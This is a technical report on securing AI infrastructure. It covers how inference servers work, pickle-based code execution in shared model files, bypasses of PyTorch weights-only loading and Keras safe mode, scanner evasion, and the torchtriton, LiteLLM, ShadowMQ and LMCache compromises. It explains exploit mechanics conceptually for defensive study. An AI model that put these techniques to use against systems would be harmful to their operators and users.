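# Security of AI infrastructure: cloud, edge, terminals, networks and open-source frameworks

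## The parts of an AI system and what needs protecting

AI infrastructure is the software, hardware and network links that train, store and run AI models. It includes servers in large data centres, small computers in factories and street cameras, phones and laptops, the traffic between them, and the open-source software that most of them share. Much of its security is ordinary computer security, such as passwords, patches and backups. The rest arises because the machines hold a model, which is a very large file of numbers. An attacker can steal the model by copying this file, or change what the model does by altering it.

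Someone who wants to make a model misbehave can search mathematically for inputs that fool it or break into the computers around it. Smith and Ingram (2025), two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that breaking in is often more practical for an attacker who already has some access. This is their judgement rather than a count of incidents, but it is a good reason to study the machines separately from the model's own weaknesses.

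### Cloud, edge, terminal and transmission

The usual Chinese way of dividing AI systems comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* by TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards. It describes an AI system as including a cloud side (data-centre machines that serve many users), an edge side (machines near the source of the data), a terminal side (devices with the user) and the network transmission between them. It also identifies two kinds of risk to this infrastructure: vulnerabilities in software frameworks, and the conventional risks of any software and hardware. TC260 recommended adding AI-specific requirements to the conventional ones. By 2019, Chinese security companies had repeatedly found vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and Caffe, two frameworks then in wide use.

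According to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards work, 29 companies and institutions compiled the paper, including Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba, and TC260 officially released it on 27 December 2019. Its scope is wider than the English title suggests because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as the translators note in the English edition from CSET (2020), a research centre at Georgetown University. TC260's list of infrastructure risks starts with open-source code and framework flaws and ends with systems that behave unpredictably or respond badly to the people who use them.

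"Edge" is the least settled of the four terms. TC260 itself, in its chapter on data, describes AI systems as usually having just a cloud side and a terminal side. Much English-language writing uses "edge AI" for anything outside the data centre. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) counts glucose sensors and wearable health monitors as edge AI, along with drones and factory sensors. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) applies the term to everything from edge servers to small sensors, and in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) the "edge" is the user's own device. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the edge from the terminal, placing edge servers at mobile base stations or on a company's premises to serve nearby devices.

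This report distinguishes edge machines from terminals by who has physical access to them, because that matters most for security. An edge machine is mostly unattended, like a camera on a pole, a gateway in a substation or a server in the back room of a shop, so the main concern is a stranger tampering with it. A terminal is in the hands or home of a legitimate user who knows the unlock code and may also be the attacker, for instance because they want the model stored on it. The report uses both terms this way even where its sources use them differently. Some machines fit both descriptions, such as a car that is driven by day and parked unattended on the street at night.

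### Training, weights and inference

A model is a collection of weights, numbers that determine how strongly each feature of the input affects the output. During training, according to Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, a program runs through the training data many times, compares the model's predictions with the right answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most developers take a trained model and train it a little further on their own data. Tampering with the original model can then carry over to every model they build on it.

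Inference means using the finished weights to produce an answer. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which accelerators do much faster than ordinary processors. An accelerator is usually a GPU (a chip originally designed for graphics) or, in phones, an NPU (a smaller chip for neural networks). Almost all developers use a framework such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX instead of writing the code for this work from scratch. The framework supplies the standard components of a model and passes the arithmetic to the accelerator. Both training and inference need the framework, so a flaw in it can affect both.

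Which machines can run a model depends largely on its size. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, while widely used data-centre GPUs such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 have 80 gigabytes of memory. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes a model with 405 billion weights that takes up 810 gigabytes and runs on sixteen H100s, each loading about 50 gigabytes. The two versions of Gemini Nano, a Google model that runs on phones, have 1.8 and 3.25 billion weights.

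### One request, from a phone to the cloud and back

Suppose a nurse types a question into an assistant app on a phone, in a hospital that has its own AI server in the building.

The question starts on the phone, whose operating system may include a small model, as Android does with Gemini Nano. That model can answer simple questions on the phone itself. This question is too hard for it, so the app encrypts the question and sends it over the hospital's wireless network.

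The on-site server receives the question. *Rethinking Edge-Device Collaborative LLM Inference for 6G AI Edge* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a router, a program on the edge server, identifies the type of request and picks a suitable model from several on the server. In this case none is good enough, so the server forwards the question over the internet to a cloud provider. Many systems skip the edge server. Apple Intelligence, for example, runs what it can on the device and sends more demanding requests to Apple's private cloud.

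In the data centre, the question reaches an inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests over a network. vLLM, a popular open-source example, runs as several processes. An API server receives requests and returns answers. An engine core decides which requests to work on next. A worker process for each GPU loads the weights and does the arithmetic. One arrangement with eight GPUs runs 17 processes. The API servers and engine cores exchange messages through sockets, which programs also use to communicate across a network.

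Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, followed a request through this code as it stood in August 2025:

1. The API server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number, and hands them to whichever engine has the shortest queue.
2. The engine puts the request in line and, when its turn comes, sets aside memory for it.
3. In the first pass, *prefill*, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer.
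4. In every later pass, *decode*, it produces the next token from everything so far. This continues until the model emits a token that marks the end, or the answer reaches its length limit.
5. The API server turns the tokens back into text and streams them, sending each piece as soon as it is ready. The words travel back through the on-site server and appear on the nurse's phone one after another.

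A model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. To avoid repeating the computation on them, the server keeps the intermediate results, known as keys and values, in a KV cache. In a standard model, each layer stores 2 × (heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number) bytes for every token, where the 2 counts one key and one value, and the heads are parallel units within the layer. A model with 80 layers, 8 heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers therefore needs about 330 kilobytes per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. About two dozen such conversations would fill an 80-gigabyte GPU even if it held no model weights. This memory is scarce, and an attacker can try to exhaust it.

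When an answer is complete, vLLM returns the cache's memory blocks to a free pool, but their contents remain usable until another request needs the space. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an old one, the server reuses the old blocks, which makes prefill faster. Data derived from the nurse's question can therefore still be in the GPU's memory after the nurse has read the answer.

The data an eavesdropper could collect from the network depends on the system's design, and not every system transmits text. *Rethinking Edge-Device Collaborative LLM Inference for 6G AI Edge* describes one variant in which the phone keeps the text, runs the first layers of the model and sends only the intermediate numbers to the edge server, which runs the remaining layers. In another, a small model on the phone drafts several tokens ahead and a large model on the server checks them in a single pass.

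### What an attacker can take, change or stop

Five things along this route are worth protecting: the weights, the training data, the prompts and answers, the credentials (passwords and the keys that programs use instead), and the accelerators' computing time. Security engineers sort possible harm under three headings, which TC260 defines for AI. Confidentiality means models and data do not leak to unauthorised people. Integrity means nobody tampers with, replaces or forges any part of the system. Availability means legitimate users can use the system and it recovers quickly after an incident.

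| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An outsider copies the model | Someone edits the numbers and the answers change | The server has no model to load |
| Training data | Outsiders read the records | False examples teach the model false lessons | The owner cannot train or retrain |
| Prompts and answers | A third party reads the conversation | Someone alters the question or the answer on the way | The user gets no answer |
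| Credentials | An attacker can sign in as the owner | An attacker adds or swaps keys | The owner cannot sign in |
| Computing time | Load and timing reveal what the owner is running | The accelerator returns wrong results | Useless work crowds out real users |

Stolen weights can endanger systems beyond the machine that held them, and the owner cannot recall the copy. TC260 observed that an attacker can use ordinary reverse engineering to recover a model file from a phone or a company's own server. According to Oesch and colleagues, an attacker who has the weights can take as long as needed to craft inputs that fool the model, and these inputs often fool other models built for the same task.

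An unnoticed change to training data can be worse than a leak. Google gives the example of an employee who, on purpose or by accident, mislabels some of the images used to train a model that detects abuse. The finished model then handles certain kinds of abuse differently, and the cause can't be found in its code. Leaks of stored data tend to have more ordinary causes. In February 2019 the Chinese company SenseNets exposed face-recognition data on more than 2.5 million people, mainly because an internal database had no password.

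In an AI camera, the input to protect is the image rather than a text prompt. In 2021, hackers gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras from the security company Verkada, whose devices ran AI locally. They also obtained customers' Wi-Fi credentials, which could give them access to other systems. Oesch and colleagues attribute the breach to a lack of basic protections, such as unique passwords and encryption of customer data.

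A credential is valuable because of what it gives access to. In Google's example, an outsider with a leaked key that allows writing to a data store can corrupt every model the owner later trains from it. Attackers collect such keys in bulk. In late 2022, a fake component of PyTorch copied environment variables, which often contain keys, from the computers that installed it.

Computing time is the easiest of the five to overlook, because an attacker can use it up without stealing or breaking anything. Google describes a malicious change to a model's code that adds layers that slow it down without contributing to the answer. Smith and Ingram list this kind of slowdown among the new aims that AI gives attackers, in addition to the older ones of stealing data and moving deeper into a network.

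### CVE identifiers, severity scores and remote code execution

Publicly disclosed flaws in frameworks and inference servers usually have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign the identifiers and publish a short record for each. Many of these organisations are software makers that number flaws in their own products. An identifier includes a year and a serial number of four or more digits, as in CVE-2014-12345, an example from the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*.

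The record often comes with a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. For versions 3 and 4, NIST, the US standards agency, lists scores up to 3.9 as low, from 4.0 as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. Version 2 had no critical band, so an old flaw with a score of 9.5 appears as "high". The forum that maintains CVSS, quoted by SecurityWeek, calls the score a measure of "technical severity". It does not measure how many machines are exposed or whether anyone is attacking them.

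NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to add its own severity score to every submission, even when the submitter had already supplied one. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST stopped routinely adding a second score (NIST, 2026). Many newer flaws now have only the score given by the body that published the record, which may be the maker of the software.

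Flaws rated critical often allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. CVE-2023-29374, an early AI example, affected LangChain, a framework that connects language models to outside data and tools. Smith and Ingram trace it to an arithmetic component that let attackers run arbitrary code through a Python function that executes text as a program. Google describes a more general case, in which a flaw in a framework's image-reading code lets attackers run code on the servers that use the model.

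On an inference server, a flaw of this kind puts most of what the table above lists at risk. The attacker's program runs with the server's permissions, and the server needs access to the weights, the prompts, the accelerators and usually some credentials. The attacker may not need to send the server a request, because in some file formats a model can carry code that runs when the server loads it.

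## Downloaded models and packages that run an attacker's code

Such code most often comes in pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch uses it by default. Developers save their trained models to files and upload them to model hubs, which are public sites for sharing models. The largest is Hugging Face. The one line of Python that loads a pickle file may also run a program that the file's author put in it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

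### How a pickle file rebuilds an object

In memory, a running program holds a model as linked Python objects, such as layers, settings and tables of weights. To save the model, Python turns these objects into a string of bytes, and deserialization reverses this step. A format such as JSON stores only plain values (text, numbers, lists), and the program that reads them determines how they are used. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which a small interpreter in Python carries out one at a time. The interpreter keeps its working values on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top.

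To rebuild a table of weights, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. An import instruction gives the name of a function and of the module (a file of Python code) that contains it. The interpreter finds that function on the user's computer and puts it on the stack.
2. Other instructions put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the dimensions of the table.
3. A call instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function, and puts the result back.
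4. Further instructions fill in details of the result or attach it to a larger object.
5. At the end, the interpreter returns whatever is on top of the stack, which is the finished object.

Programmers can choose the function in step 1 by defining a method called `__reduce__`, which specifies a function and its arguments. Python writes both into the file when it saves the object. When loading the file, Python by default imports any function or class it finds there, according to the documentation for Python's *pickle*. Python includes a function that passes commands to the operating system, so an attacker can write a file that names this function in step 1 and supplies a command in step 2. Step 3 then runs the command with the permissions of whoever is loading the model.

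Python is working as intended, so there is no bug to fix. The command runs during loading, before anyone uses the model, and the remaining instructions can still build a model that behaves normally. Python's documentation tells users never to unpickle data from an untrusted source, and Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings back to 2011. The danger is the same when a server unpickles data received over a network socket.

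PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes a PyTorch model file as a ZIP archive in which one pickle file contains the instructions for assembling the model and separate files hold the numbers. Nearly all of a large model's file is therefore plain data, which a simpler format could hold just as well.

### Formats that leave the instructions out

Hugging Face released such a format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds weights and a short description of them, and loading it doesn't call functions chosen by the file's author. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed independent security audits. GGUF, released in August 2023, also stores data without instructions and lets large language models load quickly.

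| Format | What the file holds | Code that can run during loading |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding almost any Python object | Any function the author names |
| Pickle with PyTorch's weights-only loading | The same | Functions on PyTorch's list |
| Keras archive | A JSON description of the layers, and weights | Whatever Keras accepts as a layer |
| ONNX | A graph of predefined operations, and weights | None by design |
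| Safetensors, GGUF | Weights and descriptive data | None by design |

But a file of weights can't run without code for the model's architecture, which defines the layers and the calculations in them. Well-known libraries already have this code for common architectures. For a new one, the model's author may supply Python code with the weights, and running it is as dangerous as loading a pickle file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) objects that weights-only formats in general move the question of trust from the weights to the code. PyTorch Hub is the opposite extreme from these formats. A single command downloads a project from GitHub and runs its loading code, without scanning the code or checking its integrity.

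Two smaller risks remain in the files themselves. Many language models come with a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the model's input format. A program that executes this script without restrictions may run an attacker's code. The parser, the code that reads the file, can also have bugs. For example, if it uses a false length from the file without checking it, it may write outside the memory it has reserved.

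### How many shared models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues counted model formats in Hugging Face repositories (project folders) with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. In the last count, in March 2025, about 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained a pickle model. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over that period, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a later paper on pickle security. The 2.1 billion figure overstates the exposure, because 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also had a safetensors version, which many users will have loaded instead. Repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

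Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle models in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The difference between this figure and the 45% found by Kellas and colleagues doesn't show a decline, because the two studies used different methods. Kellas and colleagues included repositories of every age and went by file extensions, while Qin and colleagues included only new repositories and checked doubtful files individually. The most likely explanation is that most new projects have moved to safer formats while people go on using the old ones. Even among the new projects, the most popular pickle model, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

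It is harder to establish how many of these files are malicious. Digregorio and colleagues cite figures from Protect AI, a company whose scanner Hugging Face uses, which had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and flagged 51,700 models for unsafe or suspicious features. But they also cite a study that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found only 91 malicious models. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand the 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless. Their sample came from popular repositories, where one would expect little malware, but most flagged files do seem to be false alarms. The real attacks are still serious, and Kellas and colleagues list malicious models that steal credentials or open a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the victim's machine.

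### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch's own defence is to keep using pickle but limit the functions that a file can call. The developers introduced this weights-only loading in version 1.13, in November 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6. The loader permits a fixed list of functions, mostly those it needs to rebuild tables of numbers, and rejects any file that names another function. It also can't import new modules while reading the file.

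In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song (2025), two security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, showed how to get around the list. They noticed that PyTorch's loading function accepted TorchScript, a format that stores a model as a program, even with weights-only loading switched on. By studying how PyTorch runs TorchScript, they achieved remote code execution. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, gives it a critical severity score of 9.3 (*CVE-2025-32434*, 2025). According to the original report, in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, PyTorch's documentation had described weights-only loading as safe, so the flaw exposed people who had followed the official advice.

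Zhou found another flaw, which became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the weights-only loader did not properly check some pickle instructions, or whether the file's stated amount of data matched the actual amount. A crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed this. PyTorch's documentation now warns that memory corruption may still be possible, and that weights-only loading doesn't protect against files designed to make a program crash or stall.

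A more basic weakness of a list of permitted functions is that it contains only names. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, replaced a permitted Python module with their own. A model file that named only permitted functions then ran the replacement's code, and weights-only loading did not block it. The replacement module can come with the model or in a separate public package, so checking the pickle file alone is not enough.

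Weights-only loading also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that PyTorch's default list would block. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Users can add functions to the list if they know which ones to trust, but many will turn the protection off. Some libraries turn it off for users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so because its models need functions outside the list.

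*PickleBall* tries to solve this by deriving a separate list for each library from its source code. In a test, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still build something harmful out of the functions a library legitimately needs.

### Keras safe mode

Keras, another popular framework, describes a model's layers in JSON, so its files look much safer than pickle files. The obvious exception is the Lambda layer, which can contain arbitrary Python code. Safe mode, on by default, refuses to load that code.

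Digregorio and colleagues got past Keras's safe mode three times. First, they wrote a JSON file that named an ordinary Python function as if it were a layer, and Keras ran it (CVE-2025-1550). In version 3.9 the developers limited imports to trusted modules, most of them part of Keras itself. The researchers then found functions inside Keras that they could misuse, including one that switches safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906). Finally, they found that Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting when loading models in the older HDF5 format (CVE-2025-9905).

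Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, declined to treat the HDF5 problem as a vulnerability because it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed it anyway, in version 3.11.3. In the same exchange, the security team wrote that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". This is the right lesson to draw from the three flaws, because a format's safety depends on the program that interprets it. JSON contains no code, but Keras was turning the names in it into function calls, much as pickle does.

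The name "safe mode" may have made matters worse. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and showed them two pieces of Keras code that differed only in this setting. With safe mode off, respondents rated their comfort at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 44 worried about an attacker running code. With it on, the average was 7.8 and eight worried. In a similar comparison, PyTorch's weights-only setting raised the average from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and personal contacts, but the Keras effect is large.

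### Scanners on model-sharing sites

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models. Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without executing them and compare the function names with a list of dangerous functions, a list of harmless ones, or both. A scanner can miss malicious code because it doesn't find the instructions that the framework would load, or because it doesn't recognise a function in them as dangerous.

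*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested both kinds of failure. It identified 22 ways in which software loads pickle-based models, and scanners entirely missed malicious content in 19 of them. It also collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, up to 89% of which got past even the best scanner. A year later, Pradhan and colleagues tested ten scanners, and the attack that replaces a permitted module evaded them 63% of the time. These results show that a clean scan is weak evidence against a capable attacker. Experts built the test files to avoid detection, however, so we can infer little from them about how much ordinary malware gets through.

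Digregorio and colleagues tested what a Hugging Face user would see. With the site's permission, they uploaded files that exploited flaws they had found in Keras and in Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced as a secure way to save models. The flaws had been public for several weeks. Two of the Skops files were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. One scanner had reported "No issue" for a type of file it could not check. Another file contained ordinary malicious pickle data under a Skops file name, and PickleScan, one of the site's scanners, classified it as "not a pickle". PickleScan flagged the file after the researchers gave it a usual pickle extension. Two other scanners had flagged the original upload as unsafe, so running several scanners helps.

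It also causes more false alarms, since Hugging Face displays the most severe result. The site labelled a Keras model "Unsafe" for containing a Lambda layer that did nothing. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged 177 of 697 harmless files, about a quarter, and that Fickling, a stricter scanner, flagged almost all of them. Many image-recognition models, for instance, need a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use. People who see this many false alarms will probably learn to ignore warnings.

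To reduce the false alarms, Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that follows how a file uses each suspicious function and asks a language model whether the use looks legitimate. In their test, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, though they assembled the test set themselves and included two attacks of their own. Relying on a language model also gives the scanner a new weakness, because an attacker who knew about DITTO might try to mislead the model.

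### torchtriton and the public package index

Installing a package can also run an attacker's code, even if the developer never opens a pickle file. AI frameworks depend on many smaller packages, which Python's installer, pip, downloads automatically. Most come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish.

In late 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions released every day, needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own index. An attacker uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. Developers who installed a nightly build told pip to use both indexes, and Smith and Ingram explain that pip preferred PyPI by default. This technique, called dependency confusion, did not require the attacker to break into PyTorch. The fake package collected environment variables, usernames, IP addresses, the computer's list of accounts and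 files from the user's home directory, and sent them to the attacker.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

In 2026, attackers took over the genuine LiteLLM package. This Python package lets an application call models from many companies through one interface, so the computers that run it usually hold keys to several paid services.

The attackers seem to have got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM used Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, connected the incident to an earlier compromise of Trivy. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, quotes LiteLLM's statement that it believed the attack had started with that compromise.

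At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published version 1.82.7 on PyPI. OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) points to malicious code in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server. Thirteen minutes later they published version 1.82.8, which added a `.pth` file. PyTorch models often have the same file extension, but this was a kind of file that Python processes every time it starts. The attackers' code could run whenever someone started any Python program on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. According to Schaumann, the code stole credentials and installed a backdoor. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported that it also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run programs under shared management.

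FutureSearch, a company that had installed the package, discovered the attack because of a mistake in the malware. The start-up file made Python keep launching copies of itself until the computer crashed. *When security scanners become the weapon*, an account of the incident by the security firm Integrity360, puts the discovery at 11:48. At 12:44 the attackers used hundreds of bots to flood the public discussion, and they closed it as "not planned" from a maintainer's account.

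Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* reports that PyPI quarantined them, blocking further downloads, after about 40 minutes. Integrity360 reports that the quarantine came at 13:38, about three hours after the first release. The longer figure is more plausible. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI, and if it discovered the malware at 11:48, version 1.82.7 had already been available for 69 minutes.

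LiteLLM and an outside firm checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. On 30 March, LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

### Pinned versions, hashes, signatures and inventories

Developers have several ways to control which files they install. The two package attacks make a good test of them.

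Pinning means naming an exact version of each package instead of accepting the latest. It would have protected anyone who had pinned an older version of LiteLLM, and it did protect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and the packages it needs. But a pinned version also keeps its old flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found that, after the first safe-mode fix in Keras, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones.

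A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. Someone who records the hash of a package or model can later confirm that a new download is the same file. A recorded hash of the real torchtriton would have exposed the fake. But a developer who first installed LiteLLM at 11:00 on 24 March and recorded its hash then would have recorded the malware's hash. LiteLLM later published hashes of the versions it had checked, which gave users a more trustworthy reference.

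A digital signature goes further, because it ties the file to whoever holds a particular secret key. Smith and Ingram recommend hashes or signatures for downloaded models, and Python's documentation suggests signing pickle data to detect tampering. If pip had required PyTorch's signature, the stranger who uploaded torchtriton could not have supplied it. A signature would probably have done little to protect LiteLLM's users, because attackers who control a project's pipeline may be able to sign whatever it publishes. A valid signature shows whose key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the file is harmless. For example, a publisher who builds a model on someone else's weights can sign the result without knowing what was in the original.

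Component inventories, often known as software bills of materials, list the packages and versions in a system. After an attack, a company can use them to check quickly whether it installed version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, though they don't block anything. The check depends on version numbers that a program can compare. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, observes that AI projects often use build numbers such as b7824, development labels such as 2.3.dev, or simply "latest". Tools that expect ordinary version numbers may miss an affected component or flag a safe one.

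None of these checks can establish that a file is harmless, so it also matters where the file is first opened. Smith and Ingram advise testing models in an isolated environment. For an unfamiliar pickle model, the user could load it once on a temporary machine with no credentials or network connection and save its weights as safetensors. Any malicious code in the file will then have nothing to steal and no way to send data out.

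## Flaws in the servers that run models

An inference server needs credentials and a network connection, so it cannot be isolated like a machine used only to inspect a model. It accepts prompts from users and, in a large installation, messages from its own components on other machines. Many of the worst flaws are in the code that handles these internal messages, because the developers assumed that outsiders could not send them.

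### The parts of an inference server

Most inference servers have the parts in this table, under various names. In vLLM, for example, the engine core is the scheduler.

| Part | What it receives | Who should be able to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Requests with prompts, and sometimes images or their web addresses | Users and their apps |
| Request parser | The contents of those requests, and uploaded model files | Users, through the public interface |
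| Scheduler | Parsed requests, and reports from workers | Other parts of the server |
| Worker processes | Instructions and tables of numbers | The scheduler and other workers |
| Cache | Keys and values from text already processed | Workers, sometimes on several machines |
| Management interface | Commands to add models, start jobs or change settings | Administrators |

All of these can run on one computer, but a model too large for one machine needs workers on several. Some operators also run prefill and decode on separate machines, so the KV cache has to cross the network between them. Each part then needs an address where it listens for connections. A part listening on 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. A part listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every network interface, including any that faces the internet. Most of the flaws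 below become dangerous when an operator switches from localhost to an address that other machines can reach.

The request parser is an exception, since it must read whatever users send. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy inference server built to record attacks. One of the flaws it imitates is in vLLM, which in some versions deserialized a field of an ordinary text request when handling images and other non-text input. Anyone who could send a prompt could therefore run code on the server by sending an object for it to rebuild.

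### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security examined the code of Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Its processes exchanged messages through ZeroMQ, a library that passes data between programs. To receive a message, the code called `recv_pyobj()`, which passes the incoming bytes directly to Python's pickle module. The socket did not require a password or key from the sender.

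A pickle message can specify any function for Python to call, so anyone who could connect to the server could run a program on it with a single message. The code didn't authenticate the sender or restrict the message to plain data. Either check would have blocked an attack by a stranger.

Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024. Oligo then searched other projects for the same pattern, which it called ShadowMQ, and found nearly identical code in five of them.

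| Project | CVE | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine, without the flaw, the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added an HMAC check |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | None in Oligo's account | Made incomplete fixes |
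| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None in Oligo's account | Had not fixed it |

MessagePack (msgpack) is a compact format for plain data. An HMAC is a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and rejects the message if the codes differ. This blocks messages from anyone without the key, but it is less secure than changing the format, because an attacker who takes over one worker may find the key there.

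Oligo attributes the spread of the flaw to copied code. The evidence for this is good for two projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no such evidence for Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM, where the simpler explanation is that `recv_pyobj()` is convenient. It lets a programmer pass any Python object between processes in one line, and Oligo cites it as an example of a risky function whose documentation gives little warning.

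Some of these flaws affect few installations. GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability* describes one that exists only when the operator switches on an experimental feature for sharing the KV cache. Modular fixed it in version 25.6.

SGLang's problems continued into 2026. Orca Security found that starting SGLang's image-generation server also starts a ZeroMQ message broker, which unpickles messages before the application can check them (CVE-2026-3059). Operators may not know the broker exists. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, responded by recommending formats such as JSON and msgpack instead of pickle. Antiproof, a security research site, describes another unprotected socket in SGLang's scheduler (CVE-2026-7301), and CERT/CC published a further case in a backup feature for models split across machines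 (CVE-2026-14890).

The same combination appeared in KTransformers, an inference framework outside Oligo's list. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes a KTransformers scheduler that listened on every network interface, required no login and unpickled whatever it received. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) records a second flaw of this type in KTransformers three months later. This was more than a year after Oligo's findings about vLLM, so fixing one project had evidently done little to warn the developers of others.

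### The LMCache flaw of October 2026

LMCache is an open-source program that speeds up vLLM and similar servers by storing their KV caches for reuse. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that workers connect to through ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026, the software company JFrog disclosed that anyone who could connect to this server could run code on it. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, has a severity score of 9.8.

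LMCache already used MessagePack, the format that Modular had adopted as its fix. But MessagePack lets programmers define their own types, and LMCache decoded one of its types with pickle. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the server unpickled this data while reading the message's arguments, before it checked the message's type, so the sender's code ran even if a later check rejected the message. A reviewer who saw only that the project used MessagePack could easily have missed the flaw.

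The vulnerable code first appeared in version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, a year after Meta repaired Llama Stack. By default the cache server listened on localhost, so only someone already on the machine could exploit the flaw. But the project's own Kubernetes example started the server on every network interface, and the official container images (ready-made bundles) ran it as root, the account with full control over the system. Operators who used both would have let a stranger run code as root in the container.

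LMCache's developers have since fixed the flaw. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a record from 16 October, lists 0.5.6 as the patched version, though The Hacker News had reported on the day of disclosure that none existed. The developers removed pickle from these messages and now accept only a fixed list of MessagePack types. They also changed the examples to listen on localhost and the containers to run without root. These last two changes make the repair better than a new message format alone, because they would also limit the damage from future flaws.

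On 6 October, a GitHub user alleged in further reports that LMCache let people read other customers' cached data without logging in. The maintainers had not confirmed this when The Hacker News wrote about it the next day.

### Memory errors in llama.cpp and Ollama

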